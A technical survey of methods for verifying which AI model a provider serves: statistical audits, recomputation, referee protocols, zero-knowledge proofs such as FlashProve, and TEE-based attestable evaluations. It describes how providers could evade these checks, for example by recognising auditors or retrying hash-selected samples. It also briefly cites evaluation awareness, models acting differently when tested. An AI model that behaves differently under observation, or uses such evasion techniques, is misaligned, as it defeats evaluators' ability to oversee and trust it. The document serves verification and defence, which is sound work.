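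Groq scored between the 16-bit model and the same model with an 8-bit cache, which fits its advertised precision. Silicon Flow advertised an 8-bit model and scored close to the 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The test did not separate this from other causes, so it doesn't show that any of the three had degraded the model.

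### Auditing a random share of replies

Nobody needs to recompute every reply to catch a provider that cheats often. If a provider substitutes a share $\alpha$ of its replies, and an audit catches a substituted reply with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ random audits all miss is

$$(1 - \alpha q)^n.$$

Suppose the provider in the example substitutes 5% of replies and each audit catches a substitute 90% of the time. A single audit then has a 4.5% chance of exposing the provider, and the chance that 100 audits all miss is $0.955^{100}$, or about 1%. For the same confidence, the auditor needs about 510 audits if the provider substitutes only 1% of replies, and about 5,100 if it substitutes 0.1%. The provider's total traffic doesn't affect these numbers.

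Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, apply this idea to closed models. They assume that a provider cheats to save money, which is worthwhile only if it cheats on many requests. An audit works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model.
2. While answering each request, it records the model's raw scores and sends the customer a commitment to them along with the reply.
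3. The auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's, and reveals that they are audits only after receiving the reply.
4. The provider recomputes the reply at full precision in a way that others can verify. It proves that the recorded scores lead to the tokens it returned, and discloses how far those scores were from the full-precision ones.

The distance is the total variation between two sets of probabilities. If the full-precision model gives "blue" 80% and "grey" 20%, and the model in use gives 74% and 26%, the distance is 0.06. Distances above 0.1 are rare on honest servers, so the auditor flags a reply that has too many of them. For Llama 3 70B, the results were:

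| What the server ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The promised 16-bit model | 0.017% | Estimated at under 0.001% |
| An 8-bit copy | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |

The researchers tested only thousands of replies and saw no false alarms, so the figure for false alarms comes from a statistical model of rare events. For other models, an audit caught an 8-bit reply as little as 1.3% of the time. Even with a detection rate of 1%, 3,000 audits would have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad reply if the provider cheats on 10% of requests.

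One flag might still be a false alarm, so Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a provider only after four flags. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million. A provider that cheated on 10% of requests would fail on at least 30% of days, so it would be very unlikely to go a month without failing.

Recording the scores reduced the server's output by 1% or less, but each audit took 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply. Auditing a reply that took ten seconds would therefore take more than an hour. Guo and colleagues say the design doesn't need trusted hardware, yet their prototype runs the audits in an Intel TDX TEE. The provider doesn't have to buy GPUs with TEEs, but the auditor still has to trust Intel. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the TEE but would require more computation.

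The proof also covers the number of tokens billed, even when the model's reasoning is hidden. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that their method treats padding that number as a kind of model substitution, but they did not test this separately.

Random audits don't help much against a provider that wants to harm one person. A company that gave worse answers to a single journalist would alter only a tiny share of its traffic, and might be willing to spend more on those answers. Guo and colleagues exclude attacks that raise the provider's costs.

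### Recomputing one path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the auditor's work further. The provider commits to its weights in advance and to all the activations behind each reply. The auditor picks one number in the model's output at random, obtains the activations and weights that feed into it, and checks the calculation. The auditor then picks one of those inputs and checks how the provider calculated it, and so on back to the prompt.

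The auditor follows a whole path of activations because checking a single random one often misses a substitution. In the researchers' experiments, the differences between models usually appeared only in later layers. The check detected every substitution of a model that behaved very differently, but this is weak evidence that it would detect an 8-bit copy, which behaves almost like the original. The provider can prepare the evidence in milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof takes minutes.

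A provider could also run the right model and then tamper with its output. With language models, the chance of detecting this can be very low, and the researchers leave the problem open. Their basic method also reveals some of the model's weights and activations to the auditor, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

### What the auditor has to see

With a closed model, only the developer and people it trusts can recompute a reply. The developer can use Token-DiFR to check its own traffic. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the 32 most likely, and Token-DiFR detected it from a modest amount of text. A check like this might have helped Anthropic find its 2025 sampling bugs sooner, but outsiders have to trust the developer to report the results.

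The auditor also needs the exact input, including any hidden system prompt. Customers can audit their own conversations, but an outside auditor would have to read other people's. Auditors can avoid this by writing their own prompts, as in IMMACULATE, if the prompts look like ordinary requests.

Token-DiFR needs the seed too, except at temperature 0. vLLM lets customers set the seed for each request, and its sampling code is public, so a provider that runs it could support these audits fairly easily. Speculative decoding makes the audits harder, because the server would also have to record whether it accepted, replaced or added each token. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to check such records but have not tested it.

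A dishonest provider could run the full model only when it expects an audit. For example, it could use the full model for every request at temperature 0, where audits are easiest, and a cheaper one for everything else. It could also recognize an auditor's account or style of question, like the filtering provider in *One Token Is Enough*. Making the provider commit to its evidence with every reply helps, because it then can't wait until a reply is chosen for audit before running the full model. INTELLECT-2's organizers used this approach with TOPLOC. They checked random batches of work, paid for valid ones and penalized invalid ones. The machines' owners didn't know in advance which batches would be checked.

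This doesn't stop a provider that recognizes the auditor before answering. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't recognize the auditor. Auditors could avoid the problem by checking a sample of real customers' requests after the provider has answered them, but they would need permission to read those requests.

### Several providers and a referee

A customer without the hardware to recompute a reply can ask two providers to run the same model. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how to settle a disagreement between them. Each provider sends the referee, who may be the customer, hashes of its intermediate results. The referee finds the first operation where the providers had the same input but different outputs, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

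If at least one provider is honest, the customer gets the right answer. If both are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. The customer also pays for at least two runs of the model.

This works only if honest providers get identical results, so Verde comes with software that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. The software made Llama 3.1 8B take 98% longer on an A100. It supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, so it could not run the example model at the promised 16 bits across several GPUs.

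*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows small differences instead. It sets a separate tolerance for each operation, based on how much that operation's results varied across four types of GPU. One provider answers, and anyone who recomputes the result and finds too large a difference can challenge it within a fixed period. The two sides then narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller parts of the calculation. For one prediction by Qwen3-8B, this took 13 rounds, and the challenger did at most about as much computing as the original prediction required.

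A mathematical limit on rounding error can sometimes settle the last step, but it is loose. Attacks designed to stay within this limit changed Qwen3-8B's answer up to 2.4% of the time. None succeeded against the measured tolerances, but applying those requires a vote by a committee with an honest majority. *VeriLLM* (2025) also relies on a vote, and lets a provider appeal to a larger committee. If the provider wins the appeal, the members who wrongly voted against it lose money.

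TAO's providers also pay a deposit, which they lose if someone proves they cheated. If checks catch 5% of bad replies and cheating saves one cent per reply, the penalty has to exceed 20 cents to make cheating unprofitable, ignoring false alarms. The deposit deters cheating only if someone checks the replies, so TAO adds random audits that users pay for.

Every provider and challenger needs the weights, so a company with a closed model would have to share them with outsiders, perhaps including competitors. Even with an open model, two providers that rent machines in the same data center could suffer the same fault and agree on the wrong answer.

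## Can a cryptographic proof show which model produced a reply?

To check a reply by recomputing it, an auditor needs either the weights or hardware they trust, so this method suits closed models poorly. A cryptographic proof needs neither. The provider publishes a commitment to its secret weights once, then supplies a proof that those weights produced a particular reply. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

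Most systems in this area produce zkSNARKs, short proofs that take far less work to check than the original computation and reveal nothing about its secret inputs. These proofs are hard to produce for a large model because they have to cover every multiplication it does. The 70-billion-weight model in the running example does about 70 billion multiplications for every token.

### Checking a product without repeating it

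Most of these multiplications happen in matrix products, where the model combines a grid of activations with a grid of weights. In this small example, $A$ holds the activations and $B$ the weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 50 in the corner is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check such a product without repeating it. The checker picks random numbers, say $r = (2, 3)$, and multiplies both sides by them:

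$$Br = (28, 38), \qquad A(Br) = (104, 236), \qquad Cr = (104, 236).$$

The two results match. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, $Cr$ would have been (104, 239). The check would miss that error only if the random number multiplying it were 0. When each random number can take a billion values, any wrong product has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

The saving grows with the size of the grids. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 grids the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. But the checker still needs the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

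### From one product to a whole model

A method called sumcheck, which dates from 1990, removes that requirement. Take the claim that 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The activations 3 and 4 lie on the line $a(x) = 3 + x$ at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and the weights 6 and 8 lie on the line $b(x) = 6 + 2x$. The check then goes like this:

1. The provider multiplies the two lines and sends the result, $g(x) = 18 + 12x + 2x^2$.
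2. The customer confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50$.
3. The customer picks a random $x$, say 5, and calculates $g(5) = 128$.
4. The provider has to show that $a(5) = 8$ and $b(5) = 16$, which do multiply to 128.

A provider that claimed 51 would have to send a different formula, such as $18 + 13x + 2x^2$. This formula gives 133 at $x = 5$, which doesn't fit. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of $x$, so a cheater is very unlikely to escape detection if the customer picks $x$ at random from a huge range.

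A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the list. The customer then needs only one number from the activations and one from the weights. The number from the weights is a random mixture of all 4,096 weights, and the provider has to prove that it matches the published commitment. An ordinary hash of the file can't support this proof, so proof systems use commitments that let the provider prove the value of a mixture without sending the weights. The number from the activations becomes a claim about the previous layer, which the customer checks in the same way, and so on back to the prompt.

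In practice, the provider calculates each "random" number by hashing everything it has fixed so far, so it can't know the number in advance. The two sides therefore don't need to exchange messages, and the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

### Why rounding and softmax are expensive

These proofs use addition and multiplication on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which makes a model's rounding awkward to prove. Suppose the model has to divide 237 by 16 and round down. The provider supplies the answer, 14, and the remainder, 13, and can easily prove that 237 = 16 × 14 + 13. But a dishonest provider could supply 13 with a remainder of 29, which also satisfies the equation. The provider therefore has to prove that the remainder is below 16, for example by writing it as four binary digits, 1101, and proving that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1) = 0$. Every rounded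 number needs its own check like this, although a single check can cover a whole matrix product.

Softmax, the step that turns a model's raw scores into shares that add up to 1, needs exponentials and division. A provider can prove a division by multiplying back. For exponentials, most recent systems use a table of precomputed answers and prove that each answer appears in it. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries, which changed the test models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

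### What zero knowledge hides

The proofs in the sumcheck example leak information about the secret weights. The customer learned that $b(5) = 16$, and a second proof might reveal that $b(3) = 12$. Only one line passes through both points, so the customer can work out that the weights are 6 and 8. A real model has far more weights, but a customer can collect many proofs. *Sable* (2026), which uses sumcheck to prove the output of open-weight models, is not zero-knowledge. Its developers estimate that such a system would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

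A zero-knowledge system mixes in random numbers so that the values the customer sees could have come from any weights. This hides the weights and activations from whoever checks the proof. The provider still sees the prompt because it runs the model as usual.

### Falling costs

In 2024, *zkLLM* reported proving one pass through a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes on a GPU, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A later paper, *zkGPT* by Qu, Sun and colleagues, still described existing methods as inefficient or unable to handle language models at all. The company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, from noze, cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core, but notes that the preprint describes no experimental setup.

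An open-source system called VerInf was the first to prove output from a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on a small desktop machine, according to a report for a Chinese technology site (孙, 2026, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*). The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check, so a customer would gain little from it.

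### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve's proof of the same model's output is a file of about 19 megabytes that a customer can check in 17 seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

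Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, every token goes through one shared expert and one that the model selects from 128 others. FlashProve proves that the selection was correct and proves the computation of only the experts that ran. The amount of proving work therefore depends on the 17 billion weights in use rather than all 400 billion.

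Before serving anyone, the provider spends about 39 minutes making the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. Each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once. The provider answers requests as usual and creates the proofs afterward, on separate hardware that repeats the calculation from a full record. One H100 GPU with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory is enough, because the software loads the weights onto the GPU a section at a time.

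| Measure | Result for requests of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|
| Proving one request at a time | About 58 seconds each, or 17.6 tokens per second |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 223 seconds in total, or 110 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 18.78 megabytes per request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times as much; 94 times at vLLM's heaviest tested load |

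Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that proving 64 requests together reached 123 tokens per second, but that this is unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to the project's guide.

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, including those in the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered only the first token of the reply and showed that the committed model gave that token the highest score. 孙 reports that the researchers also tried proofs covering every token of the reply, which took no measurably longer. The speed was about 39 tokens per second when counting only the reply. Customers need to know which tokens a proof covers, because a provider that proves only the first token could generate the rest with another model.

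The overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to vLLM's prefill, and servers generate new text more slowly than they prefill. For requests with long replies, the overhead compared with ordinary service would be lower, but still far too high for a provider to prove everything it serves. If the provider proved one reply in a hundred, and learned which one only after answering, the proofs would take a little less time than the prefill for all hundred. The chance of catching a cheat would then depend on how often the provider cheated, as with any random audit.

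Because the proof comes later, it can't undo harm from a tampered answer or recover data that leaked through it.

FlashProve hides the weights, the activations and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture. It relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says should resist attacks by quantum computers.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The researchers therefore used the proof checker Lean to prove three properties of the protocol: an honest provider can always produce a valid proof, a dishonest one can't in practice produce a valid proof of a false claim, and the proof reveals nothing secret.

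They also wrote two programs for checking FlashProve's proofs. The Lean program is slow but is guaranteed to accept only what the theorem allows. The C++ program is for daily use, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so a person still has to compare them. No formal proof covers the program that generates the proofs. A mistake in that program shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could leak the provider's weights.

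### The limits of the prototype

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, prompt and reply together, which is roughly 750 words of English. Many programming questions alone are longer than that. In August 2026, the startup Attestable announced a system with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. noze reports that the company labels its results alpha benchmarks and that its system, too, converts matrix products to whole numbers.

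FlashProve also covers only greedy decoding (a temperature of 0). Most chat services use a higher temperature, so FlashProve could not prove many of their replies. The customer checks the proof against the whole input, so a provider that adds a hidden system prompt would have to disclose it or extend the design to keep it secret.

Anthropic's test used a third party's published 4-bit version of Maverick, converted to whole-number arithmetic. A proof like this would show the customer in the running example that a 4-bit model produced the reply, but the customer paid for a 16-bit one.

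### Is the integer version the model in service?

Song considers this the more basic weakness of FlashProve and similar systems. Providers serve models in floating-point formats such as bfloat16, but the proof covers an integer copy of the model. If two tokens are nearly tied, the service may answer "blue" where the integer copy would have chosen "grey". The provider then can't prove its answer, even though it has done nothing wrong. The two versions are more likely to diverge in long texts.

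A failed proof can also leak information. Whether the two versions agree depends on the secret activations, so someone who sends enough carefully chosen prompts and notes which proofs fail can learn something about the model. A provider could avoid both problems by serving the integer version. The proof would then apply to the model customers actually use, but that model would differ from the one the developer tested and might be slower.

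If the provider agrees to serve the integer model, the same proof systems have an advantage over statistical tests, because they need no rounding tolerance that a cheater could exploit. *Sable*'s proofs are exact in this way and can be checked without the weights, but they are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's. For the mixture of experts tested in *Sable*, proving also took 6 to 11 times as long per active weight and token.

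### Proving samples of the real computation

Song's FlashProve-Next addresses the objection. The server runs in its normal floating-point format, with random sampling, and saves intermediate results. After the reply, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitment then selects random blocks of the computation and random tokens, and the provider proves only those.

Each block's proof starts from the numbers the server actually fed into that block, recalculates the result, and checks that the server's own result lies within a published rounding limit. Starting from the server's numbers at every block prevents small errors from building up from block to block. The proof also covers hidden prompts and hidden reasoning without revealing them.

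The number of samples depends on how much cheating the proof has to rule out. Suppose half of the work is bad. One random sample misses it with a probability of 0.5, and 20 samples all miss it about once in a million times. That would be enough if the provider had one chance. But the provider calculates the hash itself, so it can change something irrelevant in its record, get a new selection, and try again until every sample lands on good work. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion:

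$$2^{64} \times 0.5^{k} \le 2^{-40}.$$

This requires $k = 104$. Song uses 105, which leaves a small margin, and draws that many from each of three pools of work, for a total of 315. Lower thresholds need more samples:

| Share of bad work the proof rules out | Samples | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 times |
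| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song acknowledges that, at the 50% setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every reply without violating the proven claim. The samples would often hit the skipped work anyway, but a provider that skips only a little can retry until they miss it. If it skipped a tenth of the work in one pool, each attempt would pass with probability $0.9^{105}$, or about one in 64,000, and a computer can make that many attempts quickly.

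Song argues that real cheating is usually cruder than replacing 49% of the tokens, which would mean keeping two models loaded and would save less than half of the cost. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block of that reply bad. When Song quantized all of a model's matrix products, 68% of the blocks fell outside the limits, and all did under the design's stricter count.

This argument is reasonable for lazy providers but weaker for clever ones. Song describes how a provider could blank out the prompt's activations above an early layer so that everything after it looks consistent. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of reading and storing the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. Song excludes the trick from the guarantee because its only purpose would be to fool this system. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers.

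The design is also well ahead of its tests:

| Question | What Song measured or left open |
|---|---|
| Do honest servers stay within the rounding limits? | Measured on five models: no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert calculations, or in 1.96 million other checks |
| Can the provider prove a full set of samples? | Measured only on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model; one proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time |
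| Does it work on larger models? | Qwen3-4B ran with a handful of samples; for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved one part of the system, with public weights |
| Does the newest version hide everything it should? | Open: Song has not finished the zero-knowledge proof for it |
| Can it hide what general type of model is running? | Deferred to later work |

The proof with 153 samples used a seed from outside, which leaves the provider fewer chances to retry, and allowed a higher risk of about one in a million. Song's computer-checked proofs cover important parts of the mathematics. Whether a given way of saving money produces bad blocks has to be measured separately for each model.

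### Proving one layer at a time

NanoZK makes proofs easier to produce by having the provider prove each layer of the model separately. The provider also commits to the activations that pass from one layer to the next, and the customer checks that every layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input. Different machines can prove different layers at the same time, and none needs enough memory for the whole model.

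Wang ran only small tests, on a single processor without a GPU. The largest complete layer tested had a width of 128, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Wang projects that proving all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small would take about 14 minutes one after another, or two minutes on 12 GPUs. The example model has more than 500 times as many weights as GPT-2 Small.

Wang also proposes an audit that needs less computation because it checks only the layers where an error would do the most damage. Checking half the layers this way covers more of the model's sensitivity to errors than checking a random half, but a provider that knew which layers would be checked could cheat in the others. The customer has to check every layer for full protection.

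Splitting the model doesn't resolve Song's objection, because NanoZK also uses fixed-point arithmetic, which approximates decimals with whole numbers. The approximation barely changes perplexity, which suggests that it is accurate on average. But an honest server using floating-point arithmetic could still choose a different token when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

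Some methods give up part of the guarantee to save computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds its checks on techniques that already hide the prompt from the provider. These include splitting a calculation among several parties so that none sees the whole input, and calculating on encrypted data. Both techniques add a lot of computation, so this approach saves work mainly when the customer wants that privacy anyway. The possible attacks depend on which technique the service uses.

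Anchuri and colleagues propose recomputing a single path through the model, which also takes little computation but reveals some of the weights. For a closed model serving ordinary chats, no current method gives an exact proof, keeps the weights secret and takes little computation. Spending minutes on a proof makes more sense for a single medical or legal decision that someone may dispute later, which is the kind of use Wang has in mind.

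### What a valid proof leaves out

Like a hash of the weights, a commitment isn't tied to a product name. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) formally defines the check as one that passes when some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the reply. A provider could therefore commit to a small model and sell it as its best one, and every proof would still be valid. If the model is open, an outsider can compute the commitment from the published files and compare it with the provider's, as long as the provider discloses how it converted the files and any random numbers it mixed in. If the model is closed, someone with access to the weights still has to vouch for them.

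The proof also doesn't show whether the answer is right. If the committed model recommends 100 milligrams of a drug when the correct dose is 10, the provider can still prove that the model recommended 100.

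## Can evaluators and regulators confirm that the model they tested is the one in use?

A safety evaluation applies to the weights, prompts and safeguards that the evaluator tested. The public service may use different ones at release or change them later. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside assessors received early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Tests of a final candidate are better evidence about the public model than tests of early versions, but they don't show customers that OpenAI released that candidate.

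Some evaluators deliberately test a different setup from the one in use. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give US government testers models with few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to similar terms in 2024, according to the newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Testers can learn what a model could do for someone who got around its guardrails, but they learn little about how well the guardrails work.

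### Running the test inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using a TEE to link a test result to a model's weights. The developer doesn't want to give the auditor its weights. The auditor doesn't want to give the developer its test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Their design works as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor both check the TEE's attestation.
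2. The developer sends the TEE its encrypted weights. The auditor sends the questions and the program that scores the answers, also encrypted.
3. The TEE hashes all of these, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The TEE signs a statement linking the result to the hashes and publishes it in a public log.
5. When a TEE later serves the model to customers, it fetches this statement and stops if its weights have a different hash. Each reply comes with signed evidence linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

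A customer can then confirm that a reply came from a model with a particular score. But the questions are secret, so the customer has to trust that the auditor and the regulator chose a worthwhile test.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. To fit the model into memory, the researchers used a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

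| | 4-bit copy in the TEE | 4-bit copy without a TEE | 16-bit original on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the processor without a TEE.) Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary service. The cost may be lower still, since Cai and colleagues lost at most 15% of throughput when they ran a model of the same size on an H100 in a TEE.

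The design also lets a developer test a quantized copy and serve the full model. The TEE makes the copy and attests which original it came from. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's results as a valid approximation, but in their test the copy scored 7.5 percentage points below the original on MMLU. A shorter context explains part of the gap, but a customer still can't assume that one version's results apply to the other.

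Google DeepMind tried a similar arrangement in August 2026 with four partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*). The pilot hid the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. The pilot announcement presents this as a way to stop models from seeing the questions in advance, and doesn't mention linking the results to the public Gemini service. To make that link, the public service would have to attest to its weights too.

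### Proving a benchmark score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware. The developer runs a benchmark, proves that each answer came from secret weights $W$, and publishes

$$\Big(\Pi,\; H(W),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - f(x_i)|\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ the correct answer, $f(x_i)$ the model's answer and $N$ the number of questions. $H(W)$ is a hash of the weights, and $\Pi$ proves that the developer calculated everything correctly. For example, if the correct answers to four yes-or-no questions are 1, 0, 1, 1 (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the model gives 1, 0, 0, 1, only the third answer is wrong, so the average error is 0.25.

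The developer can prove this average without revealing which questions the model got wrong. That prevents a competitor from training a copy on the answers, but it can also hide a serious problem. A face-recognition system might have good overall accuracy and still be much more accurate on white and male faces. If the developer publishes a proof for every answer, outsiders can check for this.

A customer or auditor can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from weights with the same hash. As with FlashProve, the developer can produce the proof after sending the reply. South and colleagues suggest this for medical models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. These models may need to remain auditable for years.

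Their demonstrations used small models, such as nanoGPT, which imitates GPT-2. FlashProve can now handle much larger ones, proving about 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion weights. MMLU has about 14,000 questions with one-letter answers. If each question used the full 1,024 tokens allowed per request, one GPU could prove all the answers in about a day and a half. The proofs would take up roughly 270 gigabytes, so combining them would be worthwhile. However, the 1,024-token limit rules out tests in which a model works on a long task, which are some of the most important for safety.

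With this method, the developer runs the model, so it sees the questions. It could train a model to do well on them before committing to the weights. A TEE is the better choice for a confidential test.

### From the test report to the service

Suppose an evaluator tests a closed model in February, using software that checks the service's attestations:

1. The evaluator records the hash of the weights, which begins 7f3a, and keeps the signed evidence.
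2. The evaluator publishes the results together with the hash.
3. The developer opens the service to the public in March. Customers' clients compare the hash in its attestation with the one in the report, and the two match.
4. In April, the developer switches to a smaller model, whose hash begins 22d0. The clients report a mismatch.

The mismatch means only that the February results don't cover the new model, which may be just as safe. The same procedure works with cryptographic proofs, but these use a special commitment instead of an ordinary hash. So the evaluator and the service have to use the same kind of value, or the developer has to show that the two values correspond.

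Evaluators can also check past answers using publicly logged attestations, which Miller describes as a record of what ran on a given day. If customers reported dangerous answers from April, the evaluator could check whether the tested model had produced them.

Even when a matching hash shows that the tested and deployed weights are identical, the model may behave differently in a test than in use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, among the main limits of testing only a finished model.

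### What to commit besides the weights

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. These controls change often. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers examined several versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic kept improving the classifiers. A report on one version could mislead readers about the next, even if Claude's weights stayed the same.

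| Part of the service | What the provider would commit to | What the commitment would miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text, including versions for particular apps or users | Instructions added by another company's app |
| Filters | Their weights and thresholds, and which requests they check | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
| Tools | Their descriptions, code and permissions | What a website returns on a given day |
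| Routing rules | Which requests go to which model, and any exceptions | Changes by a reseller or router |

Third-party gateways are a particular problem. Lin, Wan and colleagues note that these gateways largely keep their routing, caching and billing rules secret. An evaluator could test a model through its developer's service while many customers reach it through a gateway that sends some requests elsewhere.

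A hash of a filter doesn't show that every request passes through the filter, so a reviewer also has to check the code that enforces this.

Tests run without guardrails need an extra link between the tested model and the one in use. If the guardrails are separate filters, the developer can turn them off without changing the hash of the weights. If the developer instead trains a version that never refuses requests, the hash changes. Schnabl and colleagues say their preparation step could also cover further training, so a TEE could attest that the developer made one version from the other.

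### Updates and staged rollouts

If the provider combined everything into one hash, even a trivial edit would make February's report look out of date. With a separate hash for each part, a client could see that only the prompt had changed. Someone would still have to decide whether the change mattered, because some prompt changes do, such as Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep its answers short.

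A provider could rerun automated tests in a TEE for every release and log the results. Human investigations take too long to repeat for every release. Apollo Research's current assignment at OpenAI lasts four months, while Anthropic made three changes in about two months that affected Claude Code's quality. By the time a thorough evaluator publishes a report, the version it covers may no longer be in use.

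Providers also often release a new version gradually, perhaps to 5% of users at first, so two versions run at once. Customers can use an attestation to check which version they are using, but those in the first 5% may have one that no outsider has tested. Requiring a full evaluation before any release would protect them but delay urgent repairs to filters. An evaluator could instead publish a list of accepted hashes, remove versions with known vulnerabilities from it, and specify which kinds of change need new tests.

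### What the AViD workshop considered ready

On May 17, 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), held by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want this proof, because it could reveal tampering by insiders.

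The summary is more cautious about the individual methods:

| Method | Assessment in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Available on current processors and some AI chips, but generally impractical for large-scale use of the biggest models; limited protection against skilled physical attacks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Historically far too slow; real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years |
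| Recomputation | A prototype that deals with varying outputs |
| Power sensors | Early research; coarse evidence, but less risk of revealing secrets |
| Proving facts about training | A direction for future research |

So proving which version is in use is most feasible for moderately sized models, while the biggest models have weights of several terabytes. The assessment predates FlashProve and OpenAI's test of Private Inference. The summary gives the organizers' conclusions from the talks, not a vote of the participants, and the organizers fund research in this area.

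### Checking that chips serve only approved models

Constantin reports a more ambitious use for these proofs, in which regulators check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. Constantin connects this to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic says only that proofs could be one of several tools for verifying compliance with limits on that development.

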